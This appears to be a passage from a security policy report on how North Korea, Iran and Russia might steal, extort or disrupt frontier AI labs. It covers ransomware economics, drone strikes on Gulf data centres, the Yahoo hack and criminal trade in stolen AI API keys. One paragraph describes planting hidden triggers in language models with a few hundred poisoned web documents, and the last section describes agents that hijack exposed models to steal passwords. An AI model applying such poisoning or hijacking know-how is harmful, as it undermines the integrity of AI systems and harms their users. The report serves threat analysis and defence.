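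Attackers could instead encrypt the lab's systems and demand a ransom to restore them. Assuming a rental price of $3 per chip per hour, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $7.2 million for each day it is idle. Ten lost days would cost $72 million, and a lab might pay part of that to restart sooner, or nothing if it had good backups. Even a ransom of the full $72 million would be less than a fifth of what the thieves took from Bitget.

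Extortion fits North Korea's past behavior better than selling stolen AI assets does, because its hackers already use ransomware. In January 2025 the FBI warned that some North Korean IT workers, after their employers discovered them, had held stolen company data and source code for ransom. Such a worker at an AI company could try the same with training code, even without access to the model weights.

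### Selling access or answers

Access to a model, such as a stolen account, is much easier to sell than the model itself. The buyers are people the developer won't serve or who want to hide their identity from it. They can check that an account works by logging in. But each account sells for little, several people sharing one soon reach its usage limits, and the developer can close it at any time. Criminals already trade such accounts, so North Korea would face competition for small profits.

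A hidden way into a lab's network would be worth more, mainly to another intelligence service. The seller could prove that it worked by showing the buyer an internal document. Selling it to a second customer would make it less valuable, since two groups of intruders are more likely to set off an alarm than one. An intelligence service might pay well for sole use, but it couldn't make sure that the seller had no other customers.

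North Korea could also run the stolen model itself and charge people to use it. The main argument against this is that a thief couldn't match the developer's prices, because the labs have far more chips and spread their costs over far more customers. By the earlier figures, one copy on rented chips costs about $1,150 a day and can make about 4.3 of AISI's long hacking attempts in that time. That is about $267 an attempt, compared with about $85 at Anthropic's advertised prices. A thief who charged Anthropic's prices would lose nearly $800 a day on every copy.

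The result depends on the assumed speed of 5,000 tokens a second. A setup more than three times as fast would make a small profit at Anthropic's price, but it would still be far more expensive than DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at $1.19 an attempt.

Thieves selling access to an unreleased model would face no price competition at first, because customers couldn't get it anywhere else. But the developer could then release the model and undercut them. Criminals might pay extra for a model that doesn't refuse requests, although free models already refuse little, and buyers would have trouble telling a stolen frontier model from a free one with a false label. Selling access publicly would also reveal the theft to the developer, and would bring in very little income.

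### Using a stolen model to steal more

North Korea could avoid having to find a buyer by using the stolen model in its own heists. It could test the model on real targets, and it wouldn't have to trust a customer or share the secret. A second copy would reduce the model's value to North Korea only if other thieves used it to rob the same exchanges, or if defenders used it to find and fix the exchanges' security flaws.

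The income could be large. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026 before one succeeded. If a better model had made one more failed attack succeed, on Binance or anyone else, a theft of average size would have brought in $185 million before freezes and laundering costs. That is probably more than most buyers would pay for the weights.

But a stolen model may be only slightly more useful to hackers than a free one. The Binance hackers got in with an invented employer, a tampered download and a credential that an engineer had left on his computer. Even the laundering doesn't seem to have needed a powerful model. The hackers moved coins to a new wallet about every 25 seconds, but Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson thought they were more likely using ordinary automation with human oversight than an AI agent.

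A frontier model would help North Korea's hackers more if exchanges closed these routes and forced them to look for unknown flaws in software. Binance is already spending more on AI that detects intrusions, and other exchanges have good reason to do the same. These defenses could make deception less effective.

### A heist compared with a model theft

North Korean planners could roughly estimate the expected return from an attempted theft by multiplying the chance of success by the value of the haul and the share of that value they could expect to receive, then subtracting the cost of the attempt. In the table, only the $185 million comes from recorded thefts.

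| | Cryptocurrency theft | Theft and sale of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 2% (assumed) | 2% (assumed) |
| Value of the haul | $185 million (2026 average) | $100 million (assumed) |
| Share the thief can expect | 50% after freezes and fees (assumed) | 25%, the chance of finding a buyer (assumed) |
| Expected income | $1.85 million | $0.5 million |
| Cost of the attempt | $0.5 million (assumed) | $0.5 million (assumed) |
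| Expected return | $1.35 million | $0 |

The 2% is close to Binance's record of one successful attack and 57 failed ones, though some of the failures may have been minor. Using the same figure for the lab limits the comparison to what happens after the theft. About 54% of what was stolen from Binance escaped the authorities, and the launderers' fee would bring North Korea's share below that, so 50% may be somewhat high. The $100 million is a guess at what a rich buyer would pay for a few months' lead.

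The result depends most on the assumed 25% chance of a sale. If a government ordered the model in advance and was certain to pay, the expected return on stealing it would rise from zero to $1.5 million, slightly more than the return on the heist. Stealing the model returns more than the heist once the chance of finding a buyer exceeds 92.5%. If that chance stayed at 25%, the price would have to exceed $370 million, or a lab would have to be almost four times as easy to rob as an exchange. Nobody has published evidence of a standing order for a model.

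The return also depends on the size of the heists. At the 2021 average of $50 million, it would be zero in both columns. North Korea's success at stealing cryptocurrency has therefore made models less attractive by comparison. A large heist also takes months of skilled work. The Binance operation ran from June to October, and a team that spent those months inside a lab would give up a chance to rob another exchange.

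Fear of punishment does little to change the comparison. North Korea is already so heavily sanctioned that the United States has very little left to take away, and the American response to the Binance theft has so far focused on recovering the money.

### Access gained for money

The calculation assumes that North Korea chooses its target before it breaks in, but it may often get in first and choose afterwards. A North Korean IT worker takes whatever job he can get, and malware hidden in a popular programming tool infects whoever downloads it. Either could end up inside an AI company, and investigators have already found North Korean workers at some. The state would then have done the work of getting in for other reasons, and could decide later what to do with the access.

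Suppose a worker already inside a lab had a 10% chance of getting the weights out at no extra cost. With the same $100 million price and 25% chance of a sale, the expected return would be $2.5 million, nearly twice that of the heist. Ten per cent is too high for most remote employees, who can't access the weights, but many more can read code and internal documents, which may contain training recipes.

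American intelligence's 2026 assessment describes a single North Korean cyber programme that steals money to support the military and spies to fill gaps in the weapons programmes. It also warns that North Korea's growing use of insiders threatens targets with stronger defences. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) also covers heists, IT workers and the hacking of defence companies together.

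TraderTraitor, which steals cryptocurrency, and Kimsuky, which mainly spies, both belong to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, so one could pass access to the other without involving another agency. That makes a handover plausible but doesn't show that one has happened at an AI lab. A North Korean IT worker at a lab also has a reason not to steal, because a theft could end his salary and expose colleagues who use the same false papers or accomplices. His superiors would have to want the lab's secrets enough to risk that income.

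## Disruption as a motive, and how wars and sanctions change the targets

Disruption means stopping, damaging or corrupting a lab's work, for example by wiping its computers, bombing a data centre or tampering with a model during training. A state that steals a model has to run it, learn from it or sell it to benefit from the theft. Disruption requires none of this, but it also leaves the attacker with nothing to use or sell, so it makes sense only if the damage itself helps the state.

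### What disruption takes

Security specialists sort attacks by whether they harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply these terms to AI. Stealing weights harms confidentiality, secretly changing a model harms its integrity, and a data centre outage harms availability. Banerjee and Aarne consider availability well protected because every outage costs the company revenue. That incentive leads companies to protect against faults and ordinary hackers, but it did little to prepare commercial data centres for drones.

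An attacker can cause an outage without chips, a buyer or any understanding of AI, and can sometimes do it cheaply. Stargate UAE is an AI data centre that the Emirati company G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI and other partners. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts its cost at $30 billion for one gigawatt, or $6 billion for each 200 megawatts. Published estimates for an Iranian Shahed drone mostly fall between $20,000 and $50,000. If 100 drones at $35,000 each destroyed a tenth of one 200-megawatt cluster, Iran would have done $600 million of damage for $3.5 million. Air defences would stop many of the drones, but Iran could lose a great many and still spend less than the damage it caused.

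Corrupting a model takes more skill. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish making a model worse at its work from planting hidden behaviour in it, such as writing insecure code only for American government users. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers used 250 malicious documents to plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, but the number of documents needed hardly rose with model size in the experiment. An outsider can leave such documents on public websites without breaking into the lab, but can't control whether the lab's filters remove them.

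Banerjee and Aarne suggest that North Korea would be strongly tempted to corrupt AI agents that the US government used for its paperwork. They also point out that such attacks bring in very little money. North Korea's hackers have to earn foreign currency that sanctions have made scarce, so these attacks would compete with more profitable work.

### Reasons to disrupt a lab

A state may attack to retaliate for something its enemy has already done, or threaten damage to coerce the enemy into changing what it does next. A coercing state has a reason not to strike early, because it can't use a data centre as leverage once it has ruined it. In both cases, the attacker could also choose ports, banks or oil terminals as targets instead of an AI lab.

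Prevention is different because its targets are the most advanced labs. A state might sabotage a rival's AI project to keep the rival from gaining a decisive lead. The best-known case for expecting this is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their argument on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. A state with sole control of it could overpower its rivals, but would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they would act before finding out which one they faced. They could secretly degrade the training runs of the state's AI project, openly attack its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks,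 Schmidt and Wang expect this threat to deter governments from seeking a monopoly. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

The main objections come from RAND. Soon after the proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat isn't credible, because without nuclear weapons neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory. They also saw no obvious point at which to attack. Each government would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough, and either might start a war over a misreading. Mazarr restates the case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

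AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that misreadings are likely because spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with its R1 model in January 2025, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if labs became very resistant to hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that would be more dangerous than the threat of a cyberattack.

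These objections are strongest against a standing threat between two superpowers. They matter less for a single covert act, such as corrupting one training run, which requires neither hundreds of strikes nor an announced limit. Banerjee and Aarne still think states are unlikely to sabotage models at current levels of capability, because the United States and China are not in an urgent race and AI is not yet essential to developing weapons. Past sabotage targeted military technology or critical infrastructure, as when the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges. This becomes less reassuring as armed forces depend more on AI.

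Russia only partly fits the argument for prevention. It has no frontier project, so the United States could not respond to sabotage by doing the same to Russia. But Russia depends on its nuclear arsenal to deter stronger opponents, and AI Frontiers lists better missile defences among the things superintelligence might provide. If Moscow believed that an American lab was about to make Russian missiles useless, it would have a strong motive to intervene.

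But Russia would have to know what was happening inside the lab, and the United States could retaliate in many other ways. Sabotaging American labs would also help China take the lead, which might leave Russia more dependent on China. China has at least as much reason to stop an American monopoly, so Russia could wait for China to act. There is no public sign that Russia has threatened an AI lab for this reason. Iran has threatened AI sites several times, but its stated reasons were retaliation and coercion.

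### Iran from June 2025 to November 2026

In the 12-Day War of 2025, Iran's response to the United States was limited. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The next day Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar after giving notice, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June. On 30 June, American agencies told companies to prepare for Iranian hackers, but said they had seen no coordinated hacking campaign in the United States.

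The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and this time Iranian drones hit an American technology company's buildings within about a day. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, reported that "objects" had struck one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March and started a fire. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts the strikes before dawn, but AWS's own notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, gives the time as about 4:30 a.m. US Pacific time, or 4:30 p.m. in the UAE.

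On 2 March AWS blamed drones for damage to three of its sites in the Gulf. *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (w.media) reports that drones hit two sites in the UAE directly and that another landed close enough to a third, in Bahrain, to damage it. Accounts that describe all three data centres as "struck" are therefore imprecise. Banks, payment services and ride-hailing apps in the region went down. The main disruption lasted more than 24 hours, according to *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (Tarre, 2026), but repairs took far longer. In September, AWS still listed its services in the region as disrupted.

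It is less certain whether Iran chose these buildings because of AI. Responsible Statecraft argues that American policy had turned Gulf data centres into military assets, and notes that US forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* adds that the US military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. But AWS has data centres around the world, and nobody has shown that the damaged ones ran Claude for the military. Iran may have chosen them simply because they were large American buildings within easy range of its drones.

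Hackers can attack targets in California that are beyond the reach of drones. On 11 March a group calling itself Handala, which Western researchers link to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence, claimed to have wiped computers and phones at Stryker, an American maker of surgical and hospital equipment. Stryker confirmed a cyberattack that disrupted its systems around the world. The hackers reportedly erased the devices with the company's own tool for managing them, so they would have needed an administrator's access more than sophisticated malware. The figure for how many devices were wiped comes mainly from the group, and such groups often exaggerate.

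Stryker has no part in frontier AI. Handala justified the attack by citing the company's links to Israel, where Stryker bought a small medical firm in 2019. If such a weak connection was enough, an attack on an AI company whose model helped select targets in Iran would be easy to justify too. It is just as possible that the hackers already had a way into Stryker and found a reason afterwards.

Iranian threats against technology companies grew more specific during March. Tasnim, a news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, published a list of offices and infrastructure of American companies with Israeli links, according to an Al Jazeera report cited in Belshaw's *US Big Tech infrastructure as "legitimate targets"*. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) cites a Washington think tank's count of 29 technology facilities on Iran's target list, in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the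 UAE. The two sources may be describing the same list.

At the end of March the Guards issued the better-known list, which named 18 companies rather than buildings. They accused American technology and AI firms of helping the United States and Israel find people to assassinate. IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* gives all the names, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Palantir and G42, along with Boeing and the bank JPMorgan. The list leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, although Iran had already hit Amazon and American forces were using Anthropic's model.

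Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened to destroy one American company "for every assassination", Quartz reported. The threat was to take effect at 8 p.m. Tehran time on 1 April. Bahrain's interior ministry announced fires at company sites on 1 and 5 April and blamed Iran for both, but did not name the companies or say what they did.

On 2 April Iran said it had struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and the emirate's media office called the claim fake news. A day later the office admitted that debris from an interception had fallen on the front of Oracle's building, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). Iran may have aimed at Oracle and missed, or the debris may have come from a drone headed elsewhere, but neither would amount to destroying a company.

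### The threat against Stargate UAE

Many outlets reported the threat against Stargate UAE between 6 and 8 April, but the video containing it is older. Small Wars Journal dates it to 3 April, and TechRadar's *Iran is threatening to bomb the $30 billion Stargate AI data center* (2026) reproduces a social media post about it from that day. In the video, a spokesman for Iran's central military headquarters promised the "complete and utter annihilation" of the region's energy and technology sites that had American shareholders. The video then showed a satellite image of the Stargate construction site.

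Iran's threat was conditional on the United States carrying out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power plants and, in some accounts, desalination plants. Headlines often left out this condition. No attack on the campus had been confirmed as of 7 April, and a ceasefire was in force by 9 April. In September the site was still standing, and its builders expected to open the first 200 megawatts before the end of the year.

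The threat still affected building plans there. The Straits Times reported that Emirati officials now expect to spread the rest of the planned five-gigawatt campus across several places, and are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls. G42 says work is going ahead as planned. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the map in the video was accurate, although the location had not been public. The site is close to Al Dhafra, an air base that houses American troops and that Iran attacked during the war.

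*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends resilience of this kind to discourage attacks on AI projects, though it addresses a contest between great powers. For the UAE, this resilience will add expense and may cause delay, in which case Iran will have slowed an American-backed AI project without hitting it.

Iran renewed the threat in the autumn, when the ceasefire was still holding but an American blockade was cutting off its sea trade. Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said on state television on 12 October that Iran would target US tech assets if the United States resumed its attacks (Press TV, *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets*, 2026). He repeated the threat in a CNN interview broadcast on 30 November. "This time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers," he said (quoted in Landymore, *Local Americans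 Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers*, 2026).

Rezaei predicted that strikes on US data centres in the Middle East would set off an American economic crisis worse than that of 1929, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*. That is very unlikely. *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) cites a forecast that the United States will have about half of the world's data centre market by 2030, and notes that Gulf states have shown they can shoot down much of what Iran fires. Stephen reads the warning as an attempt to make a new war look more expensive to Washington. If he is right, the threat is a form of coercion, and it only has to make investors nervous to work.

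A strike on Stargate UAE could badly hurt OpenAI even if the company kept its best models. If each chip there uses two kilowatts, including cooling, the first 200 megawatts would run about 100,000 chips, and an idle day would cost $7.2 million, the same as in the earlier ransom example. But OpenAI does most of its work elsewhere and could move training runs and customers to other sites if they had spare capacity.

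### Russia since 2022

Russia's war in Ukraine drew in American technology companies from the start. About an hour before the invasion of 24 February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by Viasat, an American company with customers in the Ukrainian military. As a side effect, thousands of German wind turbines lost their remote connection. In May, the United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia for the hack. According to Microsoft, a Russian cruise missile also hit a Ukrainian government data centre early in the war.

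Ukraine moved many of its records to data centres abroad, with help from Amazon and Microsoft. By November 2022 Microsoft valued its aid to the country at more than $400 million. SpaceX's Starlink satellites were connecting Ukrainian troops at the front, and in October 2022 a Russian foreign ministry official told the United Nations that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could become legitimate targets. Russia has since jammed Starlink's signals, but there is no public evidence that it has destroyed a commercial satellite.

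Russia has mainly used its access to the American companies' own networks to spy. In late 2023 hackers from the SVR, its foreign intelligence service, broke into Microsoft's email and read senior executives' messages. They first looked for what the company knew about them and later reached some of its source code. Microsoft reported no damage, though an intruder with that access might have tried to cause some. In May 2025 American and allied agencies described a long espionage campaign by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence, against logistics and technology companies involved in delivering aid to Ukraine. The hackers also watched border crossings through security cameras.

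Russia has aimed most of its destructive hacking at Ukraine. In December 2023 an attack on Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, wiped thousands of servers and cut off some 24 million customers. Western officials have also blamed Russia for arson elsewhere in Europe and for a 2024 plot to kill the head of Rheinmetall, a German arms maker that supplies Ukraine. These targets were connected to the fighting or to the weapons sent to Ukraine.

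No public evidence ties Russia to an attempt to disrupt a frontier AI lab. The closest case is from November 2023, when a flood of junk traffic interrupted ChatGPT. A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility and cited OpenAI's dealings with Israel. Some researchers had suspected the group was a Russian front, but in October 2024 American prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running it and did not accuse Russia of directing them.

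Sanctions have given Russia more reason to steal technology than to destroy it, because Russia can't legally buy what it lacks. They also ended much of American technology companies' business in Russia, which had been one of Moscow's reasons for restraint.

The war has made it harder for Russia to recruit people inside companies. Britain's domestic security service, MI5, said in November 2022 that European countries had expelled about 600 Russian officials that year and that more than 400 of them were spies. The United States had already closed Russia's consulate in San Francisco, the one nearest to Silicon Valley, in 2017. These losses matter for labs because RAND's specialists worried most about human sources when it came to protecting recipes. Russia has come to depend more on hacking, which doesn't require diplomats.

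### What conflict changes

A state already at war has less to lose from getting caught. Banerjee and Aarne think that fear of exposure holds states back, since an attack on American companies damages diplomatic relations and may bring retaliation. By March 2026 American aircraft were already bombing Iran, and Iran was openly announcing its own targets. Sanctions have a similar but weaker effect, because a heavily sanctioned state still has a lot to lose from a war. Iran's limited response in June 2025 shows that even a state under attack may hold back if it expects the fighting to end soon.

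War also makes targets of companies that would not be targets in peacetime. Some are targeted because they help the enemy's forces, as Starlink does, and others because they are American and within range. In April 2026, Iran extended its threats to companies in the region whose only American connection was their shareholders. A lab that sells to the military or rents computers in the Gulf therefore takes on a risk unrelated to how good its models are.

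A government at war also needs its weapons and hackers for other things. The missiles that Iran might fire at a data centre are the same ones it needs against air bases. In June 2025 Iran shut down most of its own internet for several days, which probably hampered its hackers. Russian teams that could attack an American lab have Ukrainian networks to break into. Western agencies generally rate Iran's hackers as only modestly capable, which is another reason to expect simple attacks from Iran. But even a simple attack can wipe a company's devices, especially if the hackers got in before the war.

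Threats that were not carried out are the hardest test of this pattern. Iran threatened to strike Stargate UAE if the United States attacked power plants. Iran did not strike the site, but the US attack does not appear to have happened either, so we can't tell much about whether Iran was bluffing. The threat against the 18 companies is better evidence that Iran threatened more than it could do, since that threat took effect and no listed company is known to have lost a site. Russia's warning about satellites was vaguer, and jamming gave Moscow some of the benefit of an attack with much less risk of escalation.

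Published lists are also a poor guide to who is safe, and location predicted the attacks on Amazon better than any list did. The Guards' list left Amazon out, although the company had been hit a month before the list appeared. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) reported that drone activity had disrupted Amazon's services in Bahrain again in late March.

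Rezaei's threat has not yet been tested, because the United States had not resumed its strikes when he repeated it. If the strikes resume, Iran will have to choose between using its remaining missiles on military bases and on half-finished data centres, some of which may by then have their own air defences.

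## Russia's ties with criminal hackers

Russia could use criminal hackers as well as its own officers to break into an AI company. Many of the world's most successful criminal hackers live in Russia, and its security services have protected some of them and given work to others. Researchers call this range of ties the state–criminal nexus. The closeness of the tie matters to an AI lab because a gang that the state merely leaves alone will steal whatever pays, but one that takes orders may go after anything an intelligence officer asks for.

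### Five kinds of tie

Tolerance means that the authorities know about the criminals and leave them alone, usually as long as they don't rob Russians. Igor Turashev, for example, was a leading member of Evil Corp, a Moscow gang that extorted at least $300 million. American prosecutors charged him in 2019. Three years later he and his company came third in a programming contest run by the Wagner mercenary group, according to *Evil Corp* (2024), a paper by Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) with American and Australian police. Tolerance can end when it suits Moscow, as it did in January 2022, when the FSB security service arrested 14 suspected members of the REvil ransomware gang at Washington's request.

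The tie is closer when officials actively shield criminals and expect favours in return. Evil Corp's leader, Maksim Yakubets, is the son-in-law of Eduard Benderskiy, a former senior FSB official. After the United States sanctioned the gang in December 2019, Benderskiy gave its senior members security and kept the Russian authorities from pursuing them. The gang had already attacked and spied on NATO countries for Russian intelligence, according to the National Crime Agency's *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024). The protection may have been a reward for that work, or Benderskiy may simply have been looking after his family.

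Recruitment means that a service hires a criminal or makes him a long-term agent. Russian media have identified Dmitry Dokuchaev, an FSB officer who later ran hackers, as a former hacker known as Forb. Some recruits have little choice. Russian agents threaten hackers with charges if they refuse to cooperate, according to BloombergQuint's *Russian Agents Accused by U.S. of Masterminding Yahoo Hack*.

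An intelligence service can pay criminals for access to computers the criminals have already broken into, and the sellers may never learn who the customer is. In the closest public case, Microsoft reported in December 2024 that the FSB's Turla group had used a criminal's network of infected computers to reach Ukrainian military devices. Microsoft couldn't tell whether Turla had rented the network or secretly taken it over.

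In direct tasking, an officer chooses the target and the criminals attack it. According to Stars and Stripes (2024), the US government in 2019 accused Yakubets of "direct assistance" to the Russian state, including "acquiring confidential documents". It is less clear which agency gave the gang its orders. Re: Russia (2025), an analysis site, names the FSB, but the NCA says only that the orders came from Russian intelligence and that Yakubets sought contacts in three services.

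The Russian state also gives tasks to hacktivists, who claim political motives. In December 2025 American prosecutors said the GRU had created a group called Cyber Army of Russia Reborn. If so, the group is closer to a front than to an independent gang. They alleged that a contact linked to the GRU told the group's leaders what kinds of victims to attack, and that his organisation paid for attack services rented from criminals. Re: Russia dates the GRU's use of such "masks" to 2014.

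The ransomware gang Conti's relationship with the Russian state is less clear. Conti declared support for the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and a leaker responded by publishing tens of thousands of its internal messages. In one exchange from 2021, members discussed getting files about the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from someone linked to the investigative group Bellingcat, apparently for a contact with ties to the FSB. The messages are authentic, but criminals may exaggerate their state connections when talking to one another.

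Later police work made the connection more credible. The *Evil Corp* paper links Vitaly Kovalev to Conti and says he had a relationship with Russian intelligence. In May 2025 German police identified him as "Stern", the boss who appears throughout the messages. Together, these findings put someone with ties to Russian intelligence at the top of the gang, but they don't establish that the state directed its ordinary crimes.

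Russia's ties with criminal hackers seem to have become more organised. In October 2025 the security company Recorded Future argued that Russia had moved from passively tolerating cybercriminals to managing them, arresting some and protecting others. Foreign police can do little about cybercriminals who stay in Russia. According to a paper republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), British law enforcement probably can't keep up its pressure on Russian-speaking gangs while also dealing with Scattered Spider, a mostly English-speaking group.

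### The Yahoo case

The closest precedent for using hired criminals to steal from a technology company is the break-in at Yahoo, an American email provider with more than a billion users. The main account is the US Department of Justice's 2017 indictment, *United States of America v. Dmitry Dokuchaev*, which names two FSB officers and two criminals.

| Person | Position | Part in the operation | What he got |
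|---|---|---|---|
| Igor Sushchin | FSB officer | Chose targets | Private emails |
| Dmitry Dokuchaev | FSB officer under Sushchin | Gave the hackers tasks and entered accounts himself | Private emails |
| Alexsey Belan | Criminal hacker in Russia | Broke into Yahoo and copied its user database | Protection and profits from his own frauds |
| Karim Baratov | Hacker for hire in Canada | Broke into accounts at Google and other providers | About $100 per account |

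Belan was already on the FBI's list of most wanted cybercriminals. European police had arrested him in 2013, but he escaped to Russia, where the FSB put him to work instead of detaining him. The officers also told him how the FSB tracked hackers. Their unit was the FBI's point of contact in Moscow for cybercrime, according to *Acting Assistant Attorney General Mary B. McCord Delivers Remarks at Press Conference*, so the FBI would have asked them for help in catching Belan.

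The group got into Yahoo's network in early 2014. That November and December, Belan copied at least part of a database covering more than 500 million accounts. It held names, phone numbers, backup email addresses and a secret value for each account. In August 2015 the group took the source code Yahoo used to make login cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. With the code and the secret values, they could forge cookies and read an account without its password. They entered more than 6,500 accounts this way. An account's secret value changed whenever the user set a new password, so the stolen database gradually became less useful.

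The accounts belonged to Russian journalists, American officials, diplomats from neighbouring countries and executives. The group also looked for staff at other internet companies whose emails might help it break in elsewhere, and entered the accounts of three officers of an American cloud storage company. Some targets seem less related to foreign intelligence. Sushchin, who was working undercover at a Russian investment bank, ordered attacks on one of its board members and on that man's wife and secretary. This may have been official surveillance, but intelligence officers can also use hired hackers for their own purposes. Russian media reported that the authorities arrested Dokuchaev for treason in December 2016.

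Belan also used this access to make money. He searched emails for credit card and gift card numbers, earned commissions by redirecting people who searched Yahoo for erectile dysfunction drugs, and accessed more than 30 million accounts to collect contacts for spam. That was thousands of times as many accounts as the group entered with forged cookies to read emails. Each fraud gave Yahoo another chance to notice the intruders.

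Baratov charged very little. Dokuchaev gave him at least 80 accounts to attack, and breaking into all 80 would have cost only about $8,000. Investigators think he didn't know that his customers were spies, according to NBC Bay Area's *Hacker Sentenced to 5 Years for Major Yahoo Security Breach*. Baratov pleaded guilty and received five years in prison. The three Russians have not stood trial in the United States, so the charges against them remain allegations.

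The indictment calls the database, the account management tool and the cookie code trade secrets, and it charges the three Russians with economic espionage. But they used Yahoo's technology to read people's emails, not to build a Russian competitor. An AI company also holds its users' private conversations, uploaded documents and code, which the FSB could use without any AI chips. The Yahoo case suggests that if the FSB hired criminals to break into a lab, it would ask for particular users' conversations before model weights.

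The Yahoo case also suggests that criminals can steal a very large file. Assuming each record in the database took up one kilobyte, 500 million records would fill half a terabyte, half the size of a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits. Yahoo did not announce the theft until September 2016, nearly two years after it happened.

### How weights could pass from a gang to the state

A gang that got into an AI lab could extort the company, sell its access or pass what it found to a Russian intelligence service. Extortion would probably pay best. One of Evil Corp's victims paid a $40 million ransom, the largest on record at the time. By contrast, the only prices in the Yahoo indictment are about $100 an account. An intelligence service can also offer protection, but a gang that already feels safe in Russia needs that less.

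The gang would also have to reach the weights. Ransomware gangs usually take control of a company's office network, while a careful lab keeps its models on separate machines with tighter controls. Copying out one terabyte would then take about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, or 22 hours at a tenth of that speed. Gangs have claimed to have stolen more, including six terabytes from the American payments company Change Healthcare in 2024, but a lab could make the transfer much slower by limiting outgoing traffic.

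Even then, the gang might not recognise what it had found. Criminals look for things that a victim will pay to keep private, such as customer records, contracts and medical files. A model may be split across many large files with uninformative names, stored next to older versions and copies saved partway through training. The gang might encrypt all of these files and demand a ransom without copying any. Recognising a model is getting easier, because a hacker can now ask an AI agent what an unfamiliar file contains.

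A gang that recognised a frontier model's weights might still not steal them. It would have few buyers, and the theft would attract far more attention from American intelligence than hacking a small business. The DarkSide gang learned how damaging attention could be in May 2021, when its ransomware led to the shutdown of a major American fuel pipeline. Within about a week, DarkSide announced that it was closing, and the FBI later recovered much of the ransom.

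A gang already inside a lab would still have to complete five steps before the Russian state got the model weights: reach the weights, get them out, recognise their value, find a contact in an intelligence service and agree to hand them over. If each step has an even chance, the state gets the weights about 3% of the time (0.5^5). If an intelligence service ordered the theft in advance, that would largely take care of the last three steps and raise the figure to about 25%. The even chances are only for illustration, and the first two steps are probably much harder. Still, a gang with orders is a greater danger to weights than an equally skilled gang that the state merely tolerates.

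The service and the gang would also disagree about secrecy. A service wants to stay inside unnoticed so that it can take the next model too, while a gang has to reveal itself to demand a ransom. The gang could agree to wait, but the service would then depend on criminals to keep a valuable secret. Conti's own internal messages leaked, and Belan put the Yahoo operation at risk to earn spam commissions. Russia has good reason to use its own hackers for a target as valuable as a frontier model, and they are also more skilled than ordinary criminal gangs.

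Criminals are more useful to the state when it wants deniability or many low-effort attempts. For example, a gang could collect passwords from many AI companies and their suppliers, and an intelligence service could then buy the few it wanted. In 2024 the head of Britain's GCHQ said she was "increasingly concerned" about Russian intelligence's growing links with proxy groups, according to The Record's *UK 'increasingly concerned' about Russian intelligence links to hacktivists* (2024).

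### The trade in stolen AI accounts

Criminals already buy and sell access to AI models. Much of this trade involves API keys, long passwords that let a customer's software use a model. Someone with a stolen key can use the model at the customer's expense. They can also get around the labs' bans on users in Russia, because the account belongs to a legitimate customer in another country.

The security company Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*. One seller offered an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys, which the buyer supplies along with a list of targets. The seller claimed the tool had found 1,072 weaknesses on 199 machines, but Bitsight couldn't verify this. One of AISI's long hacking attempts with Claude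 costs about $85, so a stolen key with a $1,000 spending limit would cover eleven.

Some criminals take over the machines that run AI models, mainly to get free labour and computing power. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes an AI agent that hijacks models left exposed online and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency.

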